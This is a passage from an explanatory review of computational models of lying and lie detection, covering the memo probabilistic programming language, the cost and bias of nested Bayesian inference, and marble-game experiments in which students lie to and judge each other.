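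A researcher who fits the faulty program to people's answers in an experiment may misread them. People who lie 58 per cent of the time at these odds would seem somewhat reluctant to lie, even though the payoffs alone explain their behaviour in the correct model.

In memo, the corresponding mistake is leaving out the `E` in the contractor's last choice. The contractor's choice of report would then depend on the actual value of `judge.a`, which the contractor doesn't know, so the program wouldn't run. By the language's definition, a `chooses` statement is valid only if the agent has not already made that choice and knows the value of the expression that determines the probabilities. The contractor can know an average over the judge's possible responses without knowing the response itself.

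A programmer could not avoid this by writing that the contractor chooses `a`. In memo, a choice belongs to the agent named before the colon, so the statement would create a new variable, `contractor.a`, and leave the judge's response unchanged.

These checks catch incoherent agents but not inaccurate models. A program in which the contractor averages the possible judges' beliefs instead of their responses, and so badly overrates a lie, would pass. In memo, that contractor models a judge who cannot tell whether he or she has seen a photograph, which is strange but not contradictory. A program would also run if the judge ignored the contractor's motive or if the payoffs were wrong.

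Memo also works only with finite lists of possibilities. *memo*, an early guide to the language, recommends WebPPL or another language, Gen, for open-ended sets of hypotheses, although a long truncated list is acceptable. The contractor has only two possible reports, so the limit doesn't matter here. But someone explaining why they forgot to buy their partner's soda could give any number of excuses, and a memo program would need them listed in advance.

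Chandra and colleagues suggest where a list like that could come from. They gave a large language model, DeepSeek v4, the memo manual and a short story. In the story, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies at one of the University of California's campuses. He looks up which one and buys a plane ticket. The model had to work out whether Travis thinks she is at Irvine. It wrote a program that listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, with a guess at how attractive each way was for each campus. The program concluded that he probably does not, because he would be more likely to buy a plane ticket for Berkeley or Davis. When the researchers asked a question about driving times, the model wrote ordinary Python instead of memo. They present this as a proof of concept. The program's conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers the language model made up, and the same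 would be true of a list of excuses.

### Whether a programming language can be a theory of mind

Chandra and colleagues' main claim in the 2026 paper is that a language like memo is itself a model of an adult's theory of mind, as well as a useful tool.

They argue that earlier work lacks an account of what models of social reasoning have in common. A model of a student looking for a food truck, or of a contractor hiding a fault, describes how people reason in one situation, so it is no more a theory of mind than a circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. A programming language can express what all such models share because it is fixed and finite but allows an unlimited number of programs. In memo, agents choose according to what they want, act on their own beliefs, and cannot read or control each other's minds. On this account, someone who thinks about a new social situation is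 writing a program in a language like memo.

Chandra and colleagues argue that memo has something Python lacks, even if any general-purpose language can express the same models, because a theory is defined by what it rules out. WebPPL accepts the program in which Zoe always finds Ali and memo rejects it, so only memo contains the principle that people cannot act on facts they have no access to.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that the mind could have a specialized system for a task like this, because judging whether to believe someone can draw on any fact. A detective may catch a liar because of something about train timetables or the soil in a garden, and a system that contained all such facts would no longer be specialized. Chandra and colleagues compare memo with SQL, a language for searching databases. SQL can find the cheapest two-bedroom apartments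 near a station without built-in information about apartments, because the programmer supplies it. In the contractor program, the Python functions supply the equivalent information.

The comparison shows that a specialized system of this kind is possible, but it is weaker evidence that people have one. Chandra and colleagues chose the rules of memo to match their own intuitions, so agreement between the two is unsurprising. Some of the supporting evidence is also indirect. For example, they argue that knowledge is a simpler idea than belief, and point out that `knows` appears 87 times in 24 published memo models and `thinks` 43 times. That may reflect which situations researchers like to model. Chandra and colleagues say that memo is one candidate among many and was not designed to be the best one.

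People expect others to believe what those others want to be true, as the experiment with Josh and the marble showed, and liars exploit this. A memo programmer can give a judge wishful beliefs by putting the right probabilities inside a `thinks` block. But memo has no rule connecting what an agent wants with what it believes, so the programmer has to add the connection separately in each model. If the language is supposed to contain what people assume about minds in general, it seems to need such a rule.

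### A speaker without "thinks"

If one language can represent a theory of mind, another language can represent a different theory. Chandra and colleagues remove `thinks` and `observes` from memo but keep the rest, including `knows` and `wants`. They propose the resulting language, memo-junior, as a model of a three-year-old.

Their test case is a well-known experiment in which a child finds a pencil in a candy box, and then has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Most three-year-olds say a pencil. In memo, the friend `thinks` that the box contains candy, as the label suggests, and so guesses candy. In the nearest memo-junior program that runs, the friend `knows` what the box contains, and so guesses a pencil, as the children predict. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that the children fail because they cannot represent a false belief, an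 explanation that psychologists dispute.

The application to lying is inferred from the rules of memo-junior, which leave two ways to write the contractor's judge. In one, as in the candy box, the judge `knows` the state of the building. The judge then rejects nearly every false denial, and with the usual payoffs and noise the contractor lies only 13 per cent of the time. Such a speaker is mostly honest because he or she assumes that everyone already has the facts.

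In the other version, the judge knows what the contractor said and responds by habit, usually accepting "no fault" and taking action after "fault". The judge has no beliefs about the building. The contractor `wants` to be left alone, looks ahead to the judge's response, and so says "no fault". This assumes that the look-ahead covers other agents' responses. Chandra and colleagues' description suggests that it does, but their examples with memo-junior do not show it.

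So memo-junior is consistent with a three-year-old saying something false for gain. A child could deny eating a biscuit because denials tend to prevent a scolding. But the child could not intend to make a parent believe the denial, since that requires representing the parent's false belief. The denial would be a lie under definitions that drop the intention to be believed, but not under the traditional one.

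The missing statement should also limit what such a child can do next. An adult who has denied the fault can work out what else the judge will now believe, and so avoid ordering a repair the next morning. A speaker in memo-junior has no record of the judge's mistaken beliefs, so the speaker can't keep later statements consistent with them or fit a lie to them. The speaker could still distinguish between a listener who saw the biscuit disappear and one who didn't, because that requires only `knows`.

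A child who failed the candy-box test but tailored lies to a listener's mistaken beliefs would be evidence against memo-junior. Simple self-serving denials would not be, and neither would occasional honesty toward someone easily fooled, because the two versions of the judge predict different amounts of lying. A judge in memo-junior also could not discount a denial because of its motive, since that requires mentally modelling the contractor to work out what he would have said if the building had been sound. Such a judge would have to respond by habit or already know the truth.

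Removing a rule instead of a statement gives other variants. Without the rule that agents must know the values they use to make a choice, the language can describe omniscient beings, which Chandra and colleagues relate to how young children sometimes think of their parents. A contractor who believed the judge was omniscient would have no reason to lie and would do so only by mistake.

### Epistemic logic and degrees of belief

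Logicians developed dynamic epistemic logic, another precise way to represent beliefs about beliefs. It describes a situation as a set of possible worlds. Each agent has links from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and believes a statement if it is true in all of those linked worlds. The dynamic part is a set of rules for how events such as announcements change the links.

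The contractor example needs two worlds, one with a fault and one without. At the start, the judge's links lead to both, while the contractor's lead only to the actual one. Suppose the building has a fault, the contractor announces that it has none, and the judge is trusting. The judge's links from the faulty world now lead only to the sound one, so the judge believes that the building is sound, while the contractor still believes that it has a fault. Following the contractor's links and then the judge's leads to the sound world, which means the contractor believes the judge has been taken in. The actual world and the worlds that the judge considers possible correspond to `s` and `s'` in the program, respectively.

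In its basic form, this logic has no degrees of belief. A judge who isn't sure whether to trust the contractor still has links to both worlds after the announcement, and the links are the same whether the chance of a lie is 1 per cent or 99. With the payoffs in the example, checking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 per cent, so the logic cannot be used to work out what this judge should do, or whether a lie is worth the risk. Extended versions add probabilities, which brings them closer to the programs. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* adapts the logic to liars and to agents who can follow only a limited number of levels of belief about belief.

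The logic is better suited to general questions because a proof can cover every situation of a certain form, while each run of the contractor program gives a number for one building, one prior and one set of payoffs. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses the logic for this reason, arguing that results about a model of a single task may reveal little about the general ability. Chandra and colleagues made a similar complaint about models of food trucks, but they turned to a programming language.

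The two approaches can also be combined, because mathematicians can prove general statements about a programming language. In the conference paper, Chandra and colleagues give an example from a formal description of memo. In any memo program, an agent who knows a value is certain of it, but an agent can be certain of a value without knowing it. After a successful lie, a judge who assumes all contractors are honest is certain without knowing, because the judge assigns probability 1 to the building being sound when it has a fault.

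## Computing beliefs about beliefs

The contractor program runs almost instantly because it has only two states and two reports. Running time grows quickly in larger games because the computer repeats the judge's inference for every report the liar considers.

The repetition comes from the division in Bayes' rule. Suppose an outer query passes a value y to an inner query, which draws a value z. In the notation of Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, slightly simplified, the outer query gives each pair the weight

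ψ(y, z) × π(y, z) / Σ π(y, z′)

π is the inner query's weight before normalization, and ψ covers everything else that affects the outer query. For the contractor, y is the report, z is the state of the building, and π is the prior times the assumed lying policy. The sum in the denominator is the probability that a judge hears that report. It is 0.85 for "no fault" and 0.15 for "fault", so the computer has to calculate it separately for each report.

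Without the division, the inner weights would carry through to the contractor's choice. The contractor would then deny 97 per cent of faults instead of 85, only because judges hear "no fault" more often than "fault". With the division, what the judge observes can change the judge's belief without changing which report the contractor prefers.

### Counting the work

The marble game has 11 possible draws and 11 possible reports, one for each number from zero to ten. To choose a report, the liar needs the judge's response to all 11. To respond to one report, the judge works out how likely a liar with each of the 11 draws would be to make it. One turn of the reasoning, which adds two levels, therefore calls the previous turn's liar 11 × 11 = 121 times.

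A program that recomputes this each time makes 121 calls for one turn, 14,641 for two, and 121⁴, or about 214 million, for four. At ten million calls a second, four turns would take 21 seconds, five would take 43 minutes and six would take three and a half days. These times are for a liar with one particular draw, and computing the whole lying policy, which covers all 11 draws, would take 11 times as long.

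Nearly all of these calls repeat earlier ones. There are only 121 combinations of draw and report, so the program can compute each level once and store it as a table. The liar's table gives the probability of each report for each draw, and the judge's gives the probability of each draw for each report. The whole policy for four turns consists of eight such tables, or 968 numbers.

The count assumes that the liar considers every report, including those below the true number. If liars never under-reported, 66 of the 121 combinations would remain. The count includes calls and table entries but ignores the few additions, multiplications and exponentials that each one needs. Most importantly, it assumes that an agent's answer depends only on the draw and the report.

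Both programs use exact enumeration, which takes a finite list of possibilities with their probabilities and returns exact answers. It fails when the list is infinite or too long. Storing results postpones this problem, but the table needs an entry for each combination of values the inner answer depends on. In Bears and Tracks, a surveyor who reasoned about the company's motives would need a belief for each combination of two inspected sections and a report. With nine possible contents per section and three possible reports, there are 243 combinations. For each combination, the surveyor would have to consider nine possible contents of the company's section, so the table would have 2,187 entries.

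Repeated play is much harder to compute. Each round of the marble game has 11 possible reports and two possible responses, giving 22 outcomes, so after ten rounds there are about 27 trillion possible histories. Modelling a judge who remembers everything would require a table entry for each history. Storing results then helps only if the programmer can reduce a history to a simpler summary, such as how often the liar has been caught.

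### Sampling instead of listing

When a list is too long to go through in full, a program can average a random sample of it instead, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. For an ordinary average, the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples.

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples through a chain of random moves, as the Metropolis-Hastings sampler did in the Bears and Tracks model. It normally needs only the relative weights of the possibilities, because the total that Bayes' rule divides by cancels when two possibilities are compared. In a nested query, the total doesn't cancel because two reports have different totals.

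The program can run a second chain inside the first to sample from the judge's belief. But the judge faces a different problem with each report, so Rainforth finds that every inner call needs a new chain. He expects the method to give the right answer as the inner chains get longer, but leaves the proof to later work. A chain that stops early gives the wrong belief.

He found this fault in Anglican, a general-purpose probabilistic language. Its command for nesting one query inside another ran the inner chain for only one step, which was equivalent to using two inner samples however long the outer query ran. On a small test problem, the results were close to those the program would have produced by ignoring the inner query's data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) describes the probabilistic languages of the time as handling nested models in much the same way.

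### Why a fixed number of inner samples leaves a bias

Nested Monte Carlo uses samples at both levels. The program draws N outer values, estimates an inner average for each from M samples, applies some function to each estimate and averages the results. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues proved in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) that both N and M generally have to grow without limit for the result to converge to the exact answer. If M stays fixed, increasing N makes the result converge to a wrong answer.

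For example, suppose the contractor simulates an unlimited number of judges, but each judge estimates believability from only a few buildings, drawn at random from the correct belief after hearing "no fault".

| Buildings each judge imagines | Judge accepts | Contractor lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.812 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.927 | 0.847 |
| Exact calculation | 0.930 | 0.848 |

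In 82 per cent of cases, a judge who imagines one building is certain that the denial is true, and in the other 18 per cent the judge is certain that it is false. These estimates are right on average, but under softmax choice the chance of acceptance follows a curve as believability rises. Near the top of the curve, an overestimate of believability raises that chance only slightly, while an underestimate lowers it a lot. The judge therefore accepts too few denials when most are true and too many when most are false.

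A researcher could mistake the error from too few samples for noise in human choice, because the judge who imagines one building accepts as often as an exact judge with an inverse temperature of 1.1 instead of 2.

The bias disappears if the function applied to the inner estimate is linear. With Tan and colleagues' shortcut, in which acceptance equals believability, even one imagined case per surveyor would give the right acceptance rate on average. The bias would return if the surveyor had payoffs and chose by softmax.

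Nesting also slows convergence. Let T be the total number of samples and D the number of nested layers, with D = 0 for an ordinary average. Rainforth and colleagues give O(1/T^(2/(D+2))) as the best rate for the mean squared error. This rate requires the functions between layers to be smooth and the number of outer samples to grow as the square of the number in each inner layer. Increasing the samples equally in every layer gives only O(1/T^(1/(D+1))). The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show the increase in T needed to cut the typical error to a tenth.

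| Nested layers | Best rate | Equal-split rate | Increase in samples, best split | Increase in samples, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/T | 1/T | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/T^(2/3) | 1/T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1/T^(1/2) | 1/T^(1/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 1/T^(1/3) | 1/T^(1/5) | 1 million | 10 billion |

If the program samples at every level of reasoning, each extra level adds a layer of nested sampling. A judge who chooses by softmax meets the smoothness condition, but one who always takes the better option doesn't, because the response jumps when the probability of a lie passes the threshold. Rainforth and colleagues tested a similar jump in a simulated cancer clinic, where doctors gave chemotherapy only if its estimated chance of success exceeded a threshold. The error still fell at about the predicted rates.

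These rates apply to very large numbers of samples, and the best split for a realistic number can differ. In a test with one nested layer, the theoretical optimum was N = T^(2/3). With a thousand samples, the best choice was nearer the square root of T, and even with ten million it was only about T^0.6.

Increasing M is awkward because the program has to improve every inner estimate it has already made. Rainforth instead proposes using more samples only for new inner calls, for instance about √n samples for the nth outer draw. The early estimates stay poor, but their weight in the average shrinks as more draws are added. He proves that, with this growth rate and the same total number of samples, the variance is eventually lower than with the standard method and the bias is at most twice as large. The change also corrected Anglican's results on the test problem.

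When the outer value has only a few possibilities, a better remedy is to keep one inner estimate for each and go on refining it, so the error falls as 1/N again. In the marble game, the program would keep 11 estimates of the judge's belief, one for each report, instead of starting a new one whenever the liar considers a report. Storing results therefore helps with sampling as well as enumeration.

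### A cheaper method that computes a different choice

Some problems have too many possibilities to list in a table. In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) simulated a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser doesn't know the runner's starting point or destination and can see only within a 45-degree angle, with buildings blocking the view. The runner knows where the chaser is but not where the chaser will go. A randomized route planner generates the paths, so they can't be enumerated.

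The program uses nested importance sampling, in which each level draws random samples, weights them and passes them to the level above. At each time step, it simulates K routes for the chaser and, for each of these, L routes for the runner. A runner's route gets more weight the less a simple chaser, heading for a random destination, would see the runner. The program gives more weight to a chaser's route the longer it would keep the runner in view. The chaser then takes one step along a route chosen by weight.

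A chaser who expected a naive runner caught a naive runner in 49 of 50 simulations, but caught a runner who tried to avoid detection in only 18. A chaser who expected evasion caught the evasive runner in 28 of 50 and the naive one in 49, so the extra level of reasoning improved the catch rate against evasive runners without reducing it against naive ones. With 50 simulations of each pairing, the difference between 18 and 28 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

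Seaman and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing 2,048 runner routes per time step among the chaser routes. Using more runner routes for each chaser route generally made the estimates steadier, but the estimates became less reliable when this left only 16 chaser routes.

Unlike nested Monte Carlo, this method is valid with a fixed L. The reason is that it gives each chaser route the weight

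(1/L) × Σ exp(Rₗ)

where Rₗ is the chaser's reward if the runner takes route l. Nested Monte Carlo would use

exp((1/L) × Σ Rₗ)

The first is an average, so its errors cancel out over many draws. The second takes the exponential of an estimated average, which introduces the bias.

But the two weights also describe different chasers. The first, which is the weight from the faulty contractor program, favours gambles, while the second describes an agent with softmax choice. For example, a chaser might choose between a route that keeps the runner in view for two time steps and one that has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the runner in view for six steps and otherwise loses sight of the runner entirely. If each step in view is worth 1, a chaser with softmax choice takes the gamble 20 per cent of the time, and one who uses the first weight, the average of exponentials, takes it 85 per cent of the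 time. The method samples correctly from the distribution its designers defined, but a researcher who used it to model a liar would get one who takes risks too readily.

### How memo runs a model

The memo language uses exact enumeration. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, earlier models were slow partly because of a combinatorial explosion of possible worlds, including the worlds that each mind imagines. Memo's compiler translates a model into instructions for the computer, turning the enumeration into operations on arrays (tables with any number of dimensions).

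In the marble game, the prior is a list of 11 numbers and the assumed lying policy is an 11-by-11 array. The computer finds the judge's beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to all 11 reports at once. It multiplies each row of the policy by the prior for that draw, adds up the column for each report, and divides every entry by its column's total. It then computes the judge's expected payoffs in one array operation, applies softmax in another, and uses the results to compute the liar's array.

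None of the 121 multiplications depends on another, so the hardware can do them at the same time. Graphics processors are designed for this kind of work. Memo passes its array program to JAX, a Google library that translates it into machine code for ordinary or graphics processors. According to the guide to memo, JAX programs run well on graphics processors because array operations are easy to split up.

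This also speeds up fitting a model to people's answers. A researcher can try 100 inverse temperatures at once by adding a dimension to the array, which gives each table 12,100 entries. The calculation is differentiable, so the computer can work out how a small change in the inverse temperature or the cost of lying would alter the predictions, and adjust these constants step by step towards a better fit.

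Memo's developers report that models run at least 3,000 times faster and codebases shrink to a third of their length. In their most specific comparison, on the package page, a POMDP solver written in memo takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimized one of 200 lines. Neither the guide nor MIT's account identifies the models or hardware behind the 3,000-fold figure, and its meaning depends a good deal on whether the older program stored its results. Four turns of the marble game take 214 million calls without stored results and 968 table entries with them, so storing results alone could account for a much larger speed-up than that. If the older program already stored its results, more of a 3,000-fold gain would come from the compiler and the hardware.

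Joshua Tenenbaum, one of memo's designers, told MIT that work that might have taken a year, including writing and debugging models, could now take a week. That is only about 50 times faster, but it may matter more to a researcher than how fast the finished program runs.

Because memo accepts only finite lists, a programmer has to replace each continuous quantity with a fine grid of values. A hundred values for each of three quantities make a million combinations. If an agent imagines another agent's version of all three, the program may need a million combinations for each of the first million. Graphics processors speed up the computation but don't reduce the amount of it, and the arrays must also fit in memory.

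The chase through Bremen would be infeasible to compute if each route were a separate option, because even eight directions at each of its 28 time steps would give about 2 × 10²⁵ routes. Memo's developers also exclude models of the inference method itself, such as a model of a judge who considers a few possibilities at random and stops early. They recommend Gen for those too.

### When two programs mean the same thing

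Storing results and compiling to arrays both replace a program with a faster one, which is safe only if the new program always gives the same answer. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program leaves that program's result unchanged. *Lilac* (2023), a paper on a logic for conditional probability, cites Yizhou Zhang and Nada Amin's *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"* (2022) on contextual equivalence for programs with both nested queries and recursion.

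Two versions of the judge's inference show why contextual equivalence refers to a larger program. One version divides the weights by their total, and the other leaves them as they are. Run alone, both give a probability of 0.824 that a denial is true, because the computer normalizes the final output anyway. Inside the contractor's query, the first gives the correct lying rate of 85 per cent and the second gives 97 per cent, so the two versions are not contextually equivalent.

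Storing the judge's exact belief passes this test because an exact query returns the same distribution every time. Storing a single random draw from that belief fails, because a program that runs the query twice would get the same draw both times, when it would normally get two independent draws.

A program can safely leave out the inner division if the total is the same for every report, because the total then cancels. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) derives a more general rule for removing inner normalizations and applies it to a program in which Alice and Bob each infer where the other will go. Removing these normalizations before enumeration or sampling begins reduces the computation, but the rule fits only some programs.

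Recursion raises a further problem when its depth has no fixed limit. In an example from *Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (2024), Alice wants to choose the same café as Bob, so she reasons about his choice while he reasons about hers. At each step, Bob forgets about Alice with some probability and follows his own taste, which ends the recursion, but it can go through any number of levels first. The paper represents the program as a machine whose stack tracks the unfinished inferences, then summarizes all possible runs in a finite Markov chain with the same probabilities. A computer can use that chain to check statements about Alice's choice without cutting off the reasoning at an arbitrary level.

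## Experiments in which people lie to and judge each other

Oey and colleagues designed the marble game to test whether people lie, and judge lies, as the recursive model predicts. In the first experiment in their 2019 paper, 193 students at the University of California, San Diego, played 40 rounds each, switching between liar and judge every round. Half the marbles in the box were red. The opponent was a computer program that followed fixed rules. As the liar, it drew ten marbles and then simulated a second draw from the same box. It reported the number from the second draw if that was higher, and otherwise reported the true number. As the judge, it challenged high reports more often than low ones.

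Oey and colleagues compared the students with three models. In the first, which has no theory of mind, the liar either tells the truth or picks a higher number without considering the judge, so the average report rises in a straight line with the number of red marbles drawn. The second is the oracle model, in which the player knows the computer's habits exactly, and the third is the recursive model. In both, players exaggerate poor draws to about five and report good draws honestly, and as judges they challenge more often as the reported number rises.

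The students did the same, exaggerating draws below five and mostly reporting honestly from five upwards. This is evidence against the model of a liar with no theory of mind. The evidence about judges is weaker because the computer rarely made low reports. A judge with no theory of mind would challenge improbably low reports as well as improbably high ones, but the students saw few low reports to challenge.

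After each round, the students also saw what the computer had done, so they could have learned how it tended to play without reasoning about it. In a second experiment, Oey and colleagues gave this feedback only in four practice rounds and otherwise showed students just a running score every five rounds. They also corrected the payoffs and gave different students different boxes. The 71 students played 80 rounds each.

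| Red marbles in the box | Students | Liars exaggerated draws below about | Judges challenged half of all reports at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 19 | 7 | 8.8 |

Liars and judges both adjusted to the box. The liars' turning points of 3, 5 and 7 match the best lies in the earlier illustrative calculation for these payoffs. However, the groups were small, and Oey and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves instead of measuring how closely each model fitted them.

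### Changing the liar's goal

For the 2022 paper, Oey and colleagues ran a larger version with 212 students, who played 100 rounds each. The opponent was again a computer, but the students thought it was another person. Each student saw one of the three boxes and earned points for either red or blue marbles when playing the liar. Liars always reported the number of red marbles, so those who earned points for blue gained by reporting too few.

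This time there were three alternatives to the recursive model. In one, everybody dislikes big lies equally and adds a similar small amount to the truth. In another, some people never lie and the rest add a small amount. In the third, the liar tries to score as many points as possible but assumes that the judge challenges at random, so always claims the maximum. None of these liars would change the size of a lie depending on the box.

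Students lied more when the truth was worse for them. Each extra red marble drawn cut the odds of a lie by about a quarter when red marbles scored points, and raised the odds by about 16 per cent when blue marbles did. The two models that assume people dislike telling big lies predict roughly the same rate of lying whatever the draw.

The next table gives the average false report, adjusted to a draw of five red marbles, and the report that judges were most likely to accept.

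| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, liar scores for red | Average lie, liar scores for blue | Most accepted report, liar scores for red | Most accepted report, liar scores for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

As the recursive model predicts, people reported larger numbers when the box contained more red marbles, but the adjustment was modest. The number of red marbles in an average draw rises by six between the first box and the last, while the average lie rose by 1.5 when red scored and 1.9 when blue scored.

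Some of these averages are odd for lies. A liar who draws five and scores for red should report more than five, but the average false report from the 20 per cent box was 4.80. With the 80 per cent box, liars who scored for blue reported more red marbles than they had drawn, on average, which lost them points. This may be partly because the averages come from straight lines fitted across all draws, and a draw of five is rare in either box. But Oey and colleagues also counted every false report as a lie, including slips. Someone who misremembers a draw may well remember something more typical of the box, and such errors would also make the average false report rise with the share of red marbles.

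Judges responded to both the box and the liar's goal. A judge who only tested for improbable numbers would most readily accept two, five and eight in the three boxes, whichever colour earned the liar points. Real judges preferred reports about three marbles lower when the liar scored for red than when the liar scored for blue. They seem to have reasoned about the liar's motive, but their own stake could explain part of the difference. When the liar scored for red, the judge scored for blue, and catching a false report of nine improved the judge's position by 18 points, compared with only 2 for a false report of one. Even a judge who ignored the liar's motive would therefore have more reason to challenge the high report.

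### When the judge sees a different box

In these experiments, both players saw the same box, so a liar who adjusted to it might have been considering only what they themselves found plausible. *Lies are crafted to the audience* describes an experiment that separates the two players' beliefs. The judge saw only the marbles behind a window in the box, while the liar saw the whole box and which marbles were behind the window. For example, a box might be 20 per cent red overall but 80 per cent red behind the window. The judge would then expect about eight red marbles, while the liar would usually draw about two.

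The whole box and the window could each be 20, 50 or 80 per cent red, and the combination changed at random from round to round. The liar always scored for red. The analysis covers 258 students and excludes another 33 who failed attention checks. Oey and colleagues report the same experiment in the second half of their 2022 paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence here.

Students lied in 40 per cent of rounds. The odds of lying rose by about 40 per cent when the window was 80 per cent red rather than half red, and fell by about 20 per cent when it was 20 per cent red. The size of the lies depended much more on the window than on the whole box. What the judge could see accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in false reports, and what only the liar could see accounted for 0.3 per cent.

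This result is hard to explain unless liars consider what the judge believes. If they had avoided claims that seemed extreme to themselves, or misremembered the draw as more typical of the box, their reports would have varied with the contents of the whole box.

Some of the liars' own knowledge influenced the belief they attributed to the judge. When asked what the judge would think the box contained, they gave answers that depended mainly on the window but also shifted with the whole box. Students playing the judge mostly assumed that the liar's box looked like their own, which made them easy to exploit.

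A simpler possible explanation is that the window, a white box inside a larger black one, caught the students' eye and they matched their lies to it for that reason. A control condition with a similar white box that the judge could not see into would test this.

### Working back from a lie to the truth

In the marble game, a judge can only accept a report or challenge it. In ordinary life, people often correct a suspect claim instead. For example, when a friend who is always late promises to arrive in five minutes, they expect him in thirty. Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, studied this kind of correction with a game in which the liar physically alters the evidence.

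The liar drew 100 red and blue marbles, which appeared on a screen, and could change a marble's colour by clicking on it. The judge then saw the result and guessed how many marbles had originally been red. The judge lost a point for each marble the guess was off by. Some liars gained a point for each marble the judge overestimated by, and others for each marble the judge underestimated by.

In the low-effort condition, a liar needed one click to change each marble's colour. In the high-effort condition, the first change took one click, the second two, the third three, and so on, so changing seven marbles took 28 clicks instead of seven. Each of the 131 students played in one condition with one goal, alternating roles against a computer. Oey and Vul made the draws vary much more than random draws from a half-red jar would, so that judges could not do well by always guessing 50.

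Liars changed about 7.4 marbles on average when changes were cheap and 2.5 when they were expensive. When judges knew that the liar wanted a high guess, they guessed about 7 marbles below the number displayed, and when they knew that the liar wanted a low guess, they guessed about 6 above it. These corrections were 4.2 marbles larger when lying was cheap than when it was expensive, so the averages imply corrections of roughly 8 and 4 marbles respectively.

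However, the computer altered about five marbles in both conditions, so the judges corrected too much when lying was cheap and slightly too little when it was expensive. This difference suggests that the judges relied on an expectation about liars and had not learned the computer's habits.

Judges base such an expectation partly on how they themselves lie. Across the four conditions, the average correction almost exactly mirrored the average lie (correlation −0.98), but four pairs of averages are weak evidence. The comparison between individuals is more informative. After allowing for the differences between conditions, students who told bigger lies also made bigger corrections as judges (correlation −0.57), so how a person lied accounted for 32 per cent of the remaining variation in how that person corrected other people's lies.

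Oey and Vul conclude that people model their opponents largely on themselves. The correlation fits this, but it might also arise because students who tried harder both clicked more and corrected more. It also leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained. Oey and Vul suggest that some judges may distrust the display so much that they ignore it and rely on their prior beliefs, and that others may expect liars to behave differently from how they would themselves.

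Oey (2023), in *Strategic behavior in social environments*, reanalyses this experiment and finds that judges can remove the bias from a lie but lose precision. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that liars gain a point for each marble they add to the judge's estimate and will click up to three times for a point. In the condition that requires more clicks, they change three marbles and stop, because a fourth would take four clicks. A judge who knows this subtracts three and gets the true number. But if some liars change one marble and others five, subtracting three is right only on average.

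In simulations of this kind of communication, Oey found that liars and judges settle into a stable pattern in which the judges' estimates are accurate but less precise. If a judge always subtracts three, even an honest speaker has to add three for the judge to learn the truth. Oey gives the example of letters of recommendation, whose readers expect inflated praise, so even a writer who wants to give a fair picture has to exaggerate.

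### Lies that reflect the liar

Many psychologists explain lies by looking at the liar alone. They argue that people weigh what they can gain against their morals, their habits and their wish to think of themselves as honest. The main evidence is that people avoid big lies even when nobody could catch them. Small lies let them profit and still think well of themselves.

Supporters of this account can add that modelling the judge seems hardly worth the effort. They can cite a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo, which found that people distinguish lies from truths with only 54 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50.

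The account has also shaped policy, since it suggests encouraging honesty by appealing to people's self-image instead of trying to catch liars. However, *Lies are crafted to the audience* notes that other researchers have failed to replicate prominent experiments on such interventions. These failures are stronger evidence against the interventions than against the account, because people could dislike lying and still be hard to influence.

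Oey and colleagues reply that research on lie detection concentrated on faces and pauses and did not look at how the content of a lie fits what the judge already knows. In the marble game, the judge knows what the box contains and what the liar wants, and this knowledge makes some reports much more suspicious than others. The reply is plausible, though it limits the result to situations where the judge has such information.

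Judges can also score near chance when both sides reason carefully. In the contractor example with faults in 60 per cent of buildings, the contractor in the Nash equilibrium lies just often enough that half of all denials are false, and the judge checks half of the denials. The judge is then right about a denial half the time, although both have reasoned perfectly. Liars who choose lies that are hard to tell from the truth keep judges near chance, so a low score doesn't show that judges are guessing or that liars can ignore them.

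| Result | Liar who dislikes big lies | Liar who expects random challenges | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid the biggest lies | Predicts it | Does not | Predicts it |
| People lie more after poor draws | Does not | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Lies grow with the share of red marbles in a shared box | Only if the liar's own sense of what is normal sets the limit | Does not | Predicts it |
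| Lies follow what the judge sees through the window | Does not | Does not | Predicts it |

Only the window experiment clearly supports the account in which a liar considers the judge's beliefs. People's avoidance of the biggest lies fits both that account and the one based on conscience. Another finding from the marble game also fits both: false reports rose by only a third of a marble for each extra marble drawn. They would have risen by a full marble if liars always added a fixed amount. But reports could not go above ten, and Oey and colleagues acknowledge that this limit could have produced the smaller rise.

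The two accounts can both be true, because conscience may affect whether someone lies while the judge's beliefs affect which lie they tell. The recursive model in the 2022 paper includes something like a conscience. Oey explains that it subtracts a fitted penalty from the value of any false report, and another from the value of any challenge. The penalties apply only to the player's own final choice, so the player imagines opponents who have no reluctance to lie or challenge. Bears and Tracks gave independent evidence for a penalty on false reports, since most participants told the truth even when no report could win.

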